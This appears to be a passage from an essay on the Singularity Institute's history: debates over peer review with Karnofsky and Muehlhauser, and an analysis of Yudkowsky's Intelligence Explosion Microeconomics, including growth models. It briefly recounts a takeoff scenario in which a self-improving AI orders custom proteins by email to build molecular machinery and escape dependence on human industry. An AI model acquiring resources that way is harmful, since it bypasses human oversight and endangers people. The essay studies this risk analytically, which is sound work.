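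Karnofsky was fairly sympathetic to the institute's ideas at this point. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, and he had seen few decisive rebuttals to the institute's arguments. But he suspected that the people best able to rebut them were ignoring them, in which case the lack of good rebuttals was not much evidence that the arguments were sound.

In November 2011 a LessWrong user called quartz asked Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, what he would do about its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The user wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and that its publications, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, were "mostly high-level arguments". Yudkowsky had recently said in a talk that building a Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AI in general. If so, quartz argued, AI specialists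 should be able to recognise the institute's good work, but they weren't doing so.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that nobody had explained it properly to academic philosophers. Shulman named a few other academics who had found the institute's work helpful, and admitted that they were a minority. He said technical work was lacking because Yudkowsky had spent several years writing for a wider audience, partly to attract researchers, and was reluctant to release anything that might help people build AI. Because outsiders couldn't check unreleased work, this secrecy was a bigger obstacle to review than any dislike of journals.

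In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser at first thought quartz was complaining about the shortage of journal articles. He asked for clarification and learned that quartz wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, comparable in quality to Pearl's *Causality*. Sending the existing reports to journals would not have produced such a book, because somebody had to do the mathematics first.

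### Karnofsky's post of May 2012

Karnofsky was much more critical in May 2012, when he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute. Karnofsky had three main objections to its ideas:

- An AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, however carefully people had designed the goal.
- The institute assumed that an advanced AI must be an agent that acts on the world. It could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one for a person to follow or ignore.
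- The institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to very powerful AI. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

None of these is about a lack of referees. In the first, he even supposes that the institute has a formal argument that its AI is safe, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world have checked it. He would still put the chance of a disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way.

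He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who had posted the updateless alternative to Yudkowsky's decision theory. Dai pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or find that they had defined "secure" wrongly. Dai had himself published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Proofs that ordinary algorithms work correctly fail less often. Dai suggested in the same discussion that this is because people can test an algorithm and can more easily define what it should do. A friendly AI would be harder to test than a cryptographic scheme, and "friendly" would be harder to define than "secure". Peer review would help catch errors in the proof, but referees who share the author's definition can easily miss that the definition is wrong.

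Karnofsky separately complained that the organisation's publication output per person "seems low", that few impressive people had endorsed its specific views, and that staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He also thought they tended to explain disagreement by assuming their critics were less rational, which gave them little reason to improve their arguments.

Karnofsky's post served partly as a referee's report. He stated his objections, said what would change his mind, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute officially endorsed them. Unlike Hibbard in 2003, he could also offer an incentive, since a good answer might have earned the institute a recommendation from GiveWell. Nine people had commented on a draft, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who had also read the draft, told Karnofsky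 that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing".

By September both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had posted replies. Muehlhauser wrote *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* for a broad audience as well as for Karnofsky.

### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in philosophers' language

Muehlhauser had once been one of the critics. In March 2011, before he became an intern at the institute, he posted a guide to getting its work into mainstream journals. He had recently quit a job in IT to write about Friendly AI, and he admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal. He estimated that he had read 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and he thought the field hadn't quite caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in 2001. He blamed this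 partly on the institute, which had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals".

He expected five benefits from journals. Donors would take the institute more seriously, and it would look less like a cult. Its staff could refer people to short papers instead of repeatedly explaining why an AI shouldn't just maximise happiness. Capable researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky might start to help. Finally, publication would "invite criticism", some of which would be valid. When Muehlhauser summarised this post in December, he gave only four reasons and left out criticism, the only one of the five that was mainly about finding out whether the institute was wrong.

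To show what the work would involve, he imagined preparing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for a journal with Yudkowsky in 2004. They would begin with the existing literature on giving an AI ethical goals, which then consisted of about two dozen works. Then they would replace much of the vocabulary:

| Yudkowsky's term | What philosophers would call it |
|---|---|
| Volition | Informed desires, or what someone would want if fully informed |
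| Spread | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |
| Extrapolation, when Fred picks the wrong box | Correcting a mistake about the means to an end |
| Extrapolation, when people have "grown up farther together" | A change in the ends themselves |

Muehlhauser's most substantial criticism was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for two different things. In one case, Fred wants the diamond but is wrong about which box it is in, and few people would object to a helper who corrects him. In the other, Fred spends another 50 years growing up with other people, and he may stop caring about diamonds and start wanting things that his present self would dislike. It is much less obvious that this later Fred should decide for the present one. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky accepted the distinction as useful but had left it out because the essay didn't go far enough into implementation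 to need it.

The translation "informed desires" would also have lost the distinction Yudkowsky had made on SL4 between wanting and deciding. But a referee who asked why the ordinary phrase wasn't enough might have got him to explain that distinction in the essay itself.

The 2010 report needed less rewriting. Muehlhauser thought that *Timeless Decision Theory* was "much closer to the standard style", though not quite there yet.

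### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agreed that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* needed rewriting, but he wasn't convinced that it should be rewritten for a philosophy journal. He asked Muehlhauser whether he agreed that publishing a paper in a journal would let academics discuss it "without losing face", but that somebody would then have to write another essay to explain it to anyone who really wanted to understand it, including the philosophers. Muehlhauser disagreed, and so did several other readers. One found most academic philosophy remarkably clear, and was baffled to hear this claim from someone who cited philosophers so often.

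A paper by David Sobel had provoked the remark. Muehlhauser had recommended it as a major work on what people would want if they were fully informed. Yudkowsky looked in it for useful details about extrapolating a volition, gave up after a couple of pages, and said he wouldn't read it unless someone produced "a human-readable version". Muehlhauser conceded that it was not a model of good writing. But the objection that a perfect version of you might advise you to die also came from Sobel, so Yudkowsky had something to gain from reading more of his work.

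He also argued that his audience was the general public and competent AI researchers, not philosophers, and thought he could probably ignore anything philosophers wrote only for each other. Muehlhauser answered that the researchers he had in mind read journals such as *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, which expect the same conventions.

Yudkowsky's most practical reply was that nobody was free to write journal papers. He said that only he and Shulman could write them, and he was busy with a book. He thought a professor might be able to supervise a younger researcher who could do the work, but that hiring one wouldn't be easy.

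### Reasons against journals, and the Polymath Project

Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 and soon changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, he wrote that articles on websites seemed to get more attention and do more good than journal articles. He added that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past reviewers' biases and dislike of novelty. He thought it was easier to collaborate with and influence academics who already knew how to publish.

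As director, he defended this position in the December video. He said that journal publication takes between four months and two years, and that authors often do most of their work after acceptance, when they spend dozens of hours "tweaking sentences". He argued that this makes sense for someone seeking tenure, but that the institute was trying to solve hard problems quickly, so most of its output should be blog posts and working papers. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the thinking was done but no one had time to write it up.

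Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project, which he described by reading from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included the original one. Muehlhauser said the institute had already done something similar, if more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and LessWrong readers proposed solutions.

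The example doesn't support his conclusion very well. Gowers and Terence Tao, another participant, had both won the Fields Medal, so some of the world's best mathematicians were checking each step as it appeared. Mathematics is also a field where people can usually agree that a step is wrong. According to the passage Muehlhauser read out, months of cleaning up remained. After finding the proof on the blog, the participants still sent it to a journal for referees to check, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2012.

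The comparison with decision theory is partly fair, since Dai and others made progress on the forum. But they also complained about having to work without a written account of Yudkowsky's theory, a problem that a working paper would have solved just as well as a journal article.

### What Muehlhauser thought papers were for

In June 2012 a LessWrong contributor argued that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. The contributor gave 11 reasons, including that papers take months to appear, that publishers commonly charge at least $30 to read one, and that hardly anybody reads them. The contributor also argued that academia rewards conformity and that referees reject good papers while missing obvious mistakes. The contributor added that the institute's ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists, and that Anna Salamon was the only one of its directors and staff with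 an academic background.

A less convincing reason was that a paper states its conclusion in the abstract and then argues for it, which rewards people for defending a position instead of finding the truth. Several readers with research experience pointed out that authors usually write the abstract last.

Muehlhauser largely agreed that papers were a poor place for discussion, but said that hardly anyone used them for that. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano. They had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they already agreed on so much. He also wrote that he no longer agreed with either of his posts from 2011. Papers, he now thought, had other purposes:

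1. They interest capable people, including busy ones who read only what has passed peer review.
2. They save the staff from having to explain everything in person.
3. They bring prestige and credibility.
4. They show that the institute can do serious research.
5. They force the authors to write clearly and connect their ideas to existing work.

Finding mistakes isn't on the list, and Muehlhauser remarked that he hadn't even thought of including original research. Elsewhere in the discussion, though, he said peer review often improves a paper. Reviewers had sent him comments on two book chapters. He used the helpful ones, ignored the others, and thought the chapters were significantly better as a result.

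His opponent asked why a blog post wouldn't do if the aim was clear writing with references. Muehlhauser replied that writing that way took more effort than people thought, and that Yudkowsky in particular found it very difficult. He argued that an author who had already made the effort might as well submit the result. He also thought appearances mattered, and described a refereed chapter he had co-written as looking "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI*.

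### Which objections apply to peer review itself

Much of the dispute was about journals, but referees can check a text without a journal. In his March 2011 guide, Muehlhauser had himself advised authors to send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses, and he expected replies within a month or two. The institute could have done this with any of its reports before publishing it on its own website.

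The complaint about speed therefore applies mainly to journals, and even there an author can post a preprint while waiting. When Karnofsky looked for a current statement of the institute's position in May 2012, people referred him to a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which critics could already read although the book containing it was not yet out. Preprints also address most of the complaint about paywalls. By 2012 the institute was posting its academic publications on its own website, and Muehlhauser said far more people read them there than in the journals and books.

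The evidence on how much time journal publication takes is more mixed. Muehlhauser's opponent in June knew of a graduate student whose paper had taken hundreds of hours to get published. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, whereas the institute's staff could take a paper elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve it. But a good referee would expect the author to know the relevant literature whether or not a journal was involved, and reading it takes a lot of time. By May 2012 Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in progress and supplied only 5% to 20% of the hours himself, because remote assistants did the rest. This arrangement may have done as much as any argument to change his mind.

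The evidence on readership doesn't clearly favour either side. A reader of *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* noted that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in citations on Google Scholar. Those citations come mostly from academics, so the introduction may still have had more readers. Muehlhauser later said the chapters had strongly influenced many of the people working to reduce risks of human extinction. The chapters were free online, so they had the advantages of both kinds of publication.

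The objection that referees dislike strange ideas does apply to peer review itself, and posting a preprint doesn't remove it. An institute that chooses its own reviewers can avoid the problem, but it may choose people who already agree with it. In late 2011 Muehlhauser said he would learn more about strategy from an hour each with Christiano and Bostrom than from four hours of writing up his thinking for the public. He was probably right, since both knew the subject well, but they also shared many assumptions with him that an anonymous specialist might not have shared.

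The critics had the better argument about catching errors. One reader of the April post said that a "pretty good" paper comes back from a journal with a detailed list of criticisms and is usually much better by the time it is published. The same reader said that referees stop authors from misrepresenting other people's positions or citing earlier work selectively, problems that readers outside the field can't easily detect.

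Another reader brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He posted his work as preprints in 2002 and 2003 without submitting it to a journal. He didn't need a journal, but his proof still had to be reviewed, and other mathematicians spent years checking it. They took it seriously partly because he was already a respected mathematician, an advantage the institute didn't have.

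Acceptance by a journal adds credibility because an independent person made the decision, so private comments from friends are not enough. Refereed papers wouldn't have convinced everybody, though. Karnofsky had already discounted the institute's philosophy publications, and in 2012 he suggested that it could test itself by developing commercially viable innovations or seeking better endorsements.

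### The count of refereed work

In April 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2012) announced on its blog, as the "fun fact of the day", that its researchers had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all previous years combined. (The post now uses the name that the institute adopted in 2013.) The earlier total was five:

- Yudkowsky, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in the book *Artificial General Intelligence*
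- Yudkowsky, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*
- Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the same book
- Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", in the proceedings of a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence
- Daniel Dewey, "Learning What to Value", in the same proceedings

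The five publications are consistent with Muehlhauser's statement in March 2011 that the institute had nothing in established peer-reviewed journals. Three are book chapters, and two are papers from a conference held later that year. The editors of the books knew Yudkowsky or his work well. Goertzel, who had praised and then criticised *Creating Friendly AI*, co-edited the first, and Bostrom co-edited the second. None of the five is a version of one of the institute's main reports.

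The institute expected four journal articles and four book chapters to be published in 2012. The articles came out, but none of the chapters appeared that year. Three were for one book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. The other, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, was for a Cambridge handbook on AI that came out only in 2014. So Muehlhauser's complaint about delay was accurate, though in this case the delays were in book publishing.

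Four conference papers made up the difference, bringing the total for 2012 to eight after all. Few of the eight came from the institute's established staff. Its research associates, who were not staff, wrote four. Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the institute's undefined terms in 2003 before becoming an associate, wrote two of these. Kaj Sotala, whom the institute didn't hire until late in the year, wrote or co-wrote another three. Shulman and Bostrom wrote the remaining paper.

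The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* announced that the institute would turn from building a movement to doing research, and said it had published more than 30 research papers. The institute's lists of refereed work from 2000 to 2012 total 13 publications, even counting work by its associates, so most of those papers had not been peer reviewed.

### New editions of old reports

The institute also redesigned its existing reports. In *New SI publications design*, Muehlhauser called its publications "badly and inconsistently formatted" and asked for volunteers to move them into a template that Dewey had designed in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians and computer scientists use. Staff had previously exported the files straight from Word or Google Docs, sometimes without the author's name. They now checked the references and kept them in a central database.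 The title page of each new edition gives a suggested citation with the author, year and title, and the institute as publisher.

These changes made the reports easier to cite and made them look like academic papers. However, the staff copyedited the reports but did not referee them. The new edition of *Timeless Decision Theory* still gives death rates for gum-chewers that can't be right, and the new edition of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still has no bibliography.

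## Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics (2013): returns on improving intelligence

One of Karnofsky's objections in 2012 was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to very powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2013) defends this assumption at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He starts from Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, and asks how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, which he calls the return on *cognitive reinvestment*. If the returns are large and quick, a single AI could surpass everyone else within weeks. If they are small, an AI as clever as its makers would soon stop finding improvements.

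Microeconomics is the study of how people and firms invest for the highest return. Yudkowsky borrowed the term because an AI, like a firm, would look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

### Fermi's pile

He introduces the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Fermi's pile was built of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Here *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. As with the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky described to Horgan, growth continues only if *k* stays above one. Adding bricks raises *k*, because a neutron meets more uranium before it escapes. Cadmium-covered rods lower it by absorbing neutrons.

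Fermi pulled out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. He then announced that pulling the rod out another twelve inches would make the level keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, and he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

At that point *k* was 1.0006. But about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", meaning they came from the later breakdown of fission products and not from the fission itself. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived. The real pile doubled 14 times in 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken 1.4 seconds.

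So *k* determines whether the process takes off, and the delay between rounds determines whether anybody has time to react. Fermi knew both in advance because he understood uranium. Someone who had only watched the graph settle after each pull would have had no reason to expect the next one to be different. Yudkowsky thought people were in roughly that observer's position with AI, though he warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he wasn't arguing by analogy.

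### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky imagines an "intelligence fizzle" in which *k* is well below one. In many computing problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that each equal step in performance takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that spends work *w* on improving itself then gains only log(*w*), and adding this gain to its next effort yields log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is a million, the first result (in base 10) is 6 and the second is 6.0000026. In this world people might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but hiring humans would be cheaper, and a million copies of the AI would achieve little more than one because the easy discoveries are gone.

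"Intelligence combustion" is the case where *k* is slightly above one. The argument is that the world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest what they earn and learn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding. Replacing brains with chips needn't change this. One AI would also contribute very little to AI research compared with seven billion people. The economy might eventually double every year or even every month, but it would speed up gradually, and no single AI would get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

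In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one even for the quickest improvements. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to make further gains, but they have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better wiring, as an AI could. Rewriting its own code or renting more computers would take an AI very little time, so these improvements are like prompt neutrons. A new chip factory, which takes years, is like the delayed ones. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI then works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery.

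Yudkowsky uses protein structure prediction throughout as the threshold beyond which an AI no longer depends on human industry. It has turned out to be a poor marker. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialised program that couldn't improve itself, and molecular factories did not follow. The scenario could still happen, since it involves a much more capable AI that can design new proteins as well as predict their shapes.

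### What brains show

Yudkowsky lists about a dozen facts about growth, only some of which suggest that it is exponential. He argues that the facts can't conflict, since they are all true. They describe returns on different kinds of investment, and a good theory should fit all of them.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He argues that most of the difference in intelligence must come from how the brain works rather than its size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quite quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

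He argues that the growth does show that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, evolution should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. But over millions of years our ancestors' brains grew larger and used more energy. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

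This argument counts against the idea that returns fell sharply, but it is about the number of surviving descendants, not problem-solving ability. Slightly cleverer people might have had many more children because they outwitted their rivals or attracted mates. Yudkowsky acknowledges the possibility about mates and says that an AI working on proteins wouldn't get an outsized reward for being only slightly better.

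He also argues that if each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By his figures, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledges the objection that these are just three named fossils and nobody knows how much cleverer each one was than the last, but replies that tools, campfires and brain sizes also seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

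Yudkowsky allows that evolution may have selected harder for intelligence towards the end, but he uses mathematics to limit how much this can explain. A mutation that improves fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. If later mutations had given a hundredth of that advantage, nearly all of them would have disappeared.

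Another worry is that humans made one big gain that nobody can repeat. Once people could talk and write, knowledge built up over generations, which may explain more of the gap between humans and chimpanzees than individual cleverness does. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed such a threshold, but not that they had crossed every important one. He admitted that growth records can hardly settle the question.

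### Chess programs, speed and numbers of people

Chess provides cleaner data. Running the same chess program on exponentially more powerful computers raises its rating linearly, which seems to fit the fizzle, but better software can raise the rating without more computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on an ordinary computer that performed 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

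(Yudkowsky elsewhere gives Rybka 2.8 billion operations, and says that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second, about ten times the usual figure. Neither slip affects the argument.)

However, human programmers wrote both programs. Their success shows that there was a lot of room for better software, but not that a program could have found the improvements itself.

There is a strong physical case that minds could run much faster than human brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that thinking could run a million times faster without exotic hardware, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. Faster thinking also helps more than having more thinkers when one discovery depends on another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity,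 however many people were working on it.

A fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments. Doubling the speed of every astronomer's brain would do little to speed up astronomy, because telescope time is scarce. But many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that in those fields the researchers are slower than the equipment. Yudkowsky expected that waiting for the physical world would slow an AI, as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile, but that the waits would be short by human standards. At seventeen he had thought raw speed would be the main cause of an intelligence explosion, but he had come to expect better algorithms to matter more.

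Yudkowsky thought adding people helped least. In 1999 Kasparov played a game on the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move, and he won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine badly. They can communicate only through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy skills directly between themselves. He then learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game. In a footnote he conceded that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially", but he left the main text unchanged.

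Yudkowsky's other evidence is that the number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he saw no more change in the world between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He blamed this mainly on bureaucracy and other human failings that an AI wouldn't share. He also mentioned a simpler explanation, that later discoveries are harder to make. If so, an AI doing research would face the same difficulty. He gave no measurement that could distinguish between these explanations, and said the sociology of science wasn't his field.

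### Hanson and the use of past trends

*Moore's Law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When Yudkowsky first met Ray Kurzweil, he asked why Kurzweil's graph continued this trend unchanged past the point where a computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He expected minds that powerful to design chips faster than people do. Kurzweil answered that the trend would hold because chips would become harder to improve as their designers became smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the increase in difficulty should match the increase in intelligence.

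The simplest extrapolation in the other direction assumes that computers do the chip research and that research speeds up in proportion to the chips. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4½, and so on. The total never exceeds 36 months, so computing power would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky didn't believe this figure, but he thought the extrapolation was at least right that progress would speed up.

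His dispute with Hanson was similar. Hanson took what psychologists call the *outside view*, which means predicting how something will go from how similar things went in the past, and ignoring the reasons this case seems special. This works well for everyday plans. People tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, for example, and would do better to remember when they finished last year. Hanson applied this method to the whole history of life on Earth and found about four occasions when growth suddenly sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing he estimated that another might come within a century, after which the economy would double every week to month.

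Yudkowsky replied with the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the American central bank tried to exploit this by letting inflation rise, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the relationship broke down. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, you have to model the people whose choices produced the trend. Yudkowsky argued that every trend in Hanson's history depended on human brains staying roughly the same, so the trends couldn't be used to predict what would happen once that was no longer true.

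Hanson answered that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions. He wanted people to test them first on familiar things, where mistakes show up, and to rely on proven ones when reasoning about the distant future. Nobody had measured Yudkowsky's "optimization power" or the difficulty of improving a mind.

Hanson's own model was an economy of *ems*, software copies of scanned human brains, which firms could duplicate as needed. Yudkowsky objected that having more minds was the least interesting possibility. He thought it was better to use computing power for larger, faster or better-designed minds than for more of them. Otherwise, ten chimpanzees ought to be able to replace a human. Hanson read a draft and replied that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought their effects were negligible, since leaving out important factors is usually unavoidable.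 Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that in this case the omissions all made the estimate too low.

Yudkowsky seems right that the outside view depends heavily on what you compare AI with. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone on LessWrong chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had a success rate of 0%. But Hanson's complaint was also fair, since Yudkowsky admits in a footnote to "considerable handwaving" in his claim that better design beats speed and size, which beat numbers.

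Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether one AI would get far ahead, which depends on whether AIs share their improvements. Countries share knowledge, so a poorer one can grow faster by importing what others have already developed. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%. Chimpanzees fell further behind humans because they couldn't import human genes. Yudkowsky expected one project to win, but he conceded that open-source chess programs, whose developers borrow freely from one another, had moved him towards Hanson's view.

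### Three steps toward formality

Yudkowsky had mostly argued in words, and he proposed that other people turn the arguments into mathematics in three steps:

1. Take each person's position separately. Write down how much improvement it expects from each kind of investment, and which possibilities it considers history to have ruled out.
2. Put the positions into a common model, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
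3. Give every reasonable possibility a starting probability, update it on the historical evidence, and calculate how likely an intelligence explosion is.

He suggested that taking the project through to the third step would be about as much work as a doctoral thesis, or might need a team. Even then, he expected only a few rough yes-or-no answers. He thought the main benefit would be that people would have to write down their unstated assumptions.

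He didn't carry out even the first step for his own position. The report contains a few equations, such as the one for the spread of mutations, but none for calculating an AI's rate of improvement from its present ability. He also left open when an explosion might begin and how capable an AI would have to be to start one. He guessed that it would need less ability than a fast computerised von Neumann, but more than the optimisation programs of 2013.

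One of Yudkowsky's arguments may be impossible to formalise. A superintelligent AI would search for opportunities that people don't know about, so the returns could be higher than anyone can calculate. He was uneasy about this argument, because one that nobody can defeat would sound just as good if it were false, and he said that his case didn't depend on it. He also acknowledged his bias, saying that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

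### A later growth equation

Economists have since supplied something close to what he asked for. The equation below isn't in the report. It adapts one that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe ordinary research:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research scales. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Duplicated work and increasing difficulty are the two explanations for slow science that Yudkowsky couldn't separate, and each has its own exponent here.

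Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. Now suppose that AIs do all the research, so that doubling A also doubles R. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, and the next doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. With λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
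| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |
| 0.9 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 2 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

When β is 0.5, infinitely many doublings take only 3.4 years in total, so the equation predicts infinite quality at that point. Real software would reach some limit first. When β is 1, growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's combustion. When β is 2, A grows by the same amount each year, which is slower than combustion but doesn't stop like his fizzle.

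The row for 0.9 is a problem for his claim that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or "break through" into a fast explosion, with only a narrow border between the two. When β is just below λ, growth accelerates so gradually that the eleventh doubling still takes half as long as the first, and people would have years to notice.

The equation also supports part of his argument about Moore's Law. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, and is often quoted as such, but an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period. If λ is 1, this makes β about 0.2, well within the explosive range. If chip designers had run on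 their own chips and needed nothing else, Moore's Law would have sped up dramatically.

They did need other things, such as factories, and so does AI research. Software can improve itself quickly, but testing a new idea usually means training a model on expensive chips, which better software can't produce. Suppose research effort therefore grows only as the square root of A. Then each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ/2</sup> times as long as the last. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, this factor is 1, and the explosion in the first row of the table becomes steady exponential growth.

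### Release and readers

The institute released the report on 29 April 2013. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* described it as a 93-page technical report on an open problem in the institute's research, and linked to a public discussion and a private mailing list for "technical discussants". The institute promised to send its own research on the subject to the list first. The private list gave specialists somewhere to talk, but outsiders might not see the best criticism.

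On LessWrong, Yudkowsky called the report a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to his debate with Hanson. It is about 40,000 words long. He hoped it would inspire work by economists, or by people who knew enough economics to build models. The institute later reprinted it at the end of its e-book of the debate.

One reader thought that a competent technical writer could turn the report into a paper "suitable for submission within a couple of days, maybe a week". The reader said that a lot would have to be cut, but that there was enough material for a good paper or two. The time estimate was probably optimistic, since an economics journal would have wanted the model that Yudkowsky was asking others to build. The report did receive some informal review from Hanson, Bostrom, Shulman and Christiano, and several footnotes record their corrections. These footnotes show some of what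 the critics said, which the version history of *Creating Friendly AI* does not.

Economists did take up the subject, but how much the report influenced them is less clear. Aghion, Jones and Jones list it in the references of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. But when they introduce the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself, they credit Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil, and they refer readers to the economist William Nordhaus for an overview. Nordhaus issued his paper as a working paper in 2015, and the journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), followed six years later.

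Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, which is closer to Hanson's approach than to Yudkowsky's. Their main point is that growth may be limited more by what is essential and hard to improve than by what we do well. Suppose a research project takes nine months of thinking and one month of laboratory work. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten months to a little over one, and even infinite speed can't get it below one month. In their model, if tasks can't easily substitute for one another, runaway growth seems to require automating every task. If tasks can substitute more easily, runaway growth could happen while people still do some of them.

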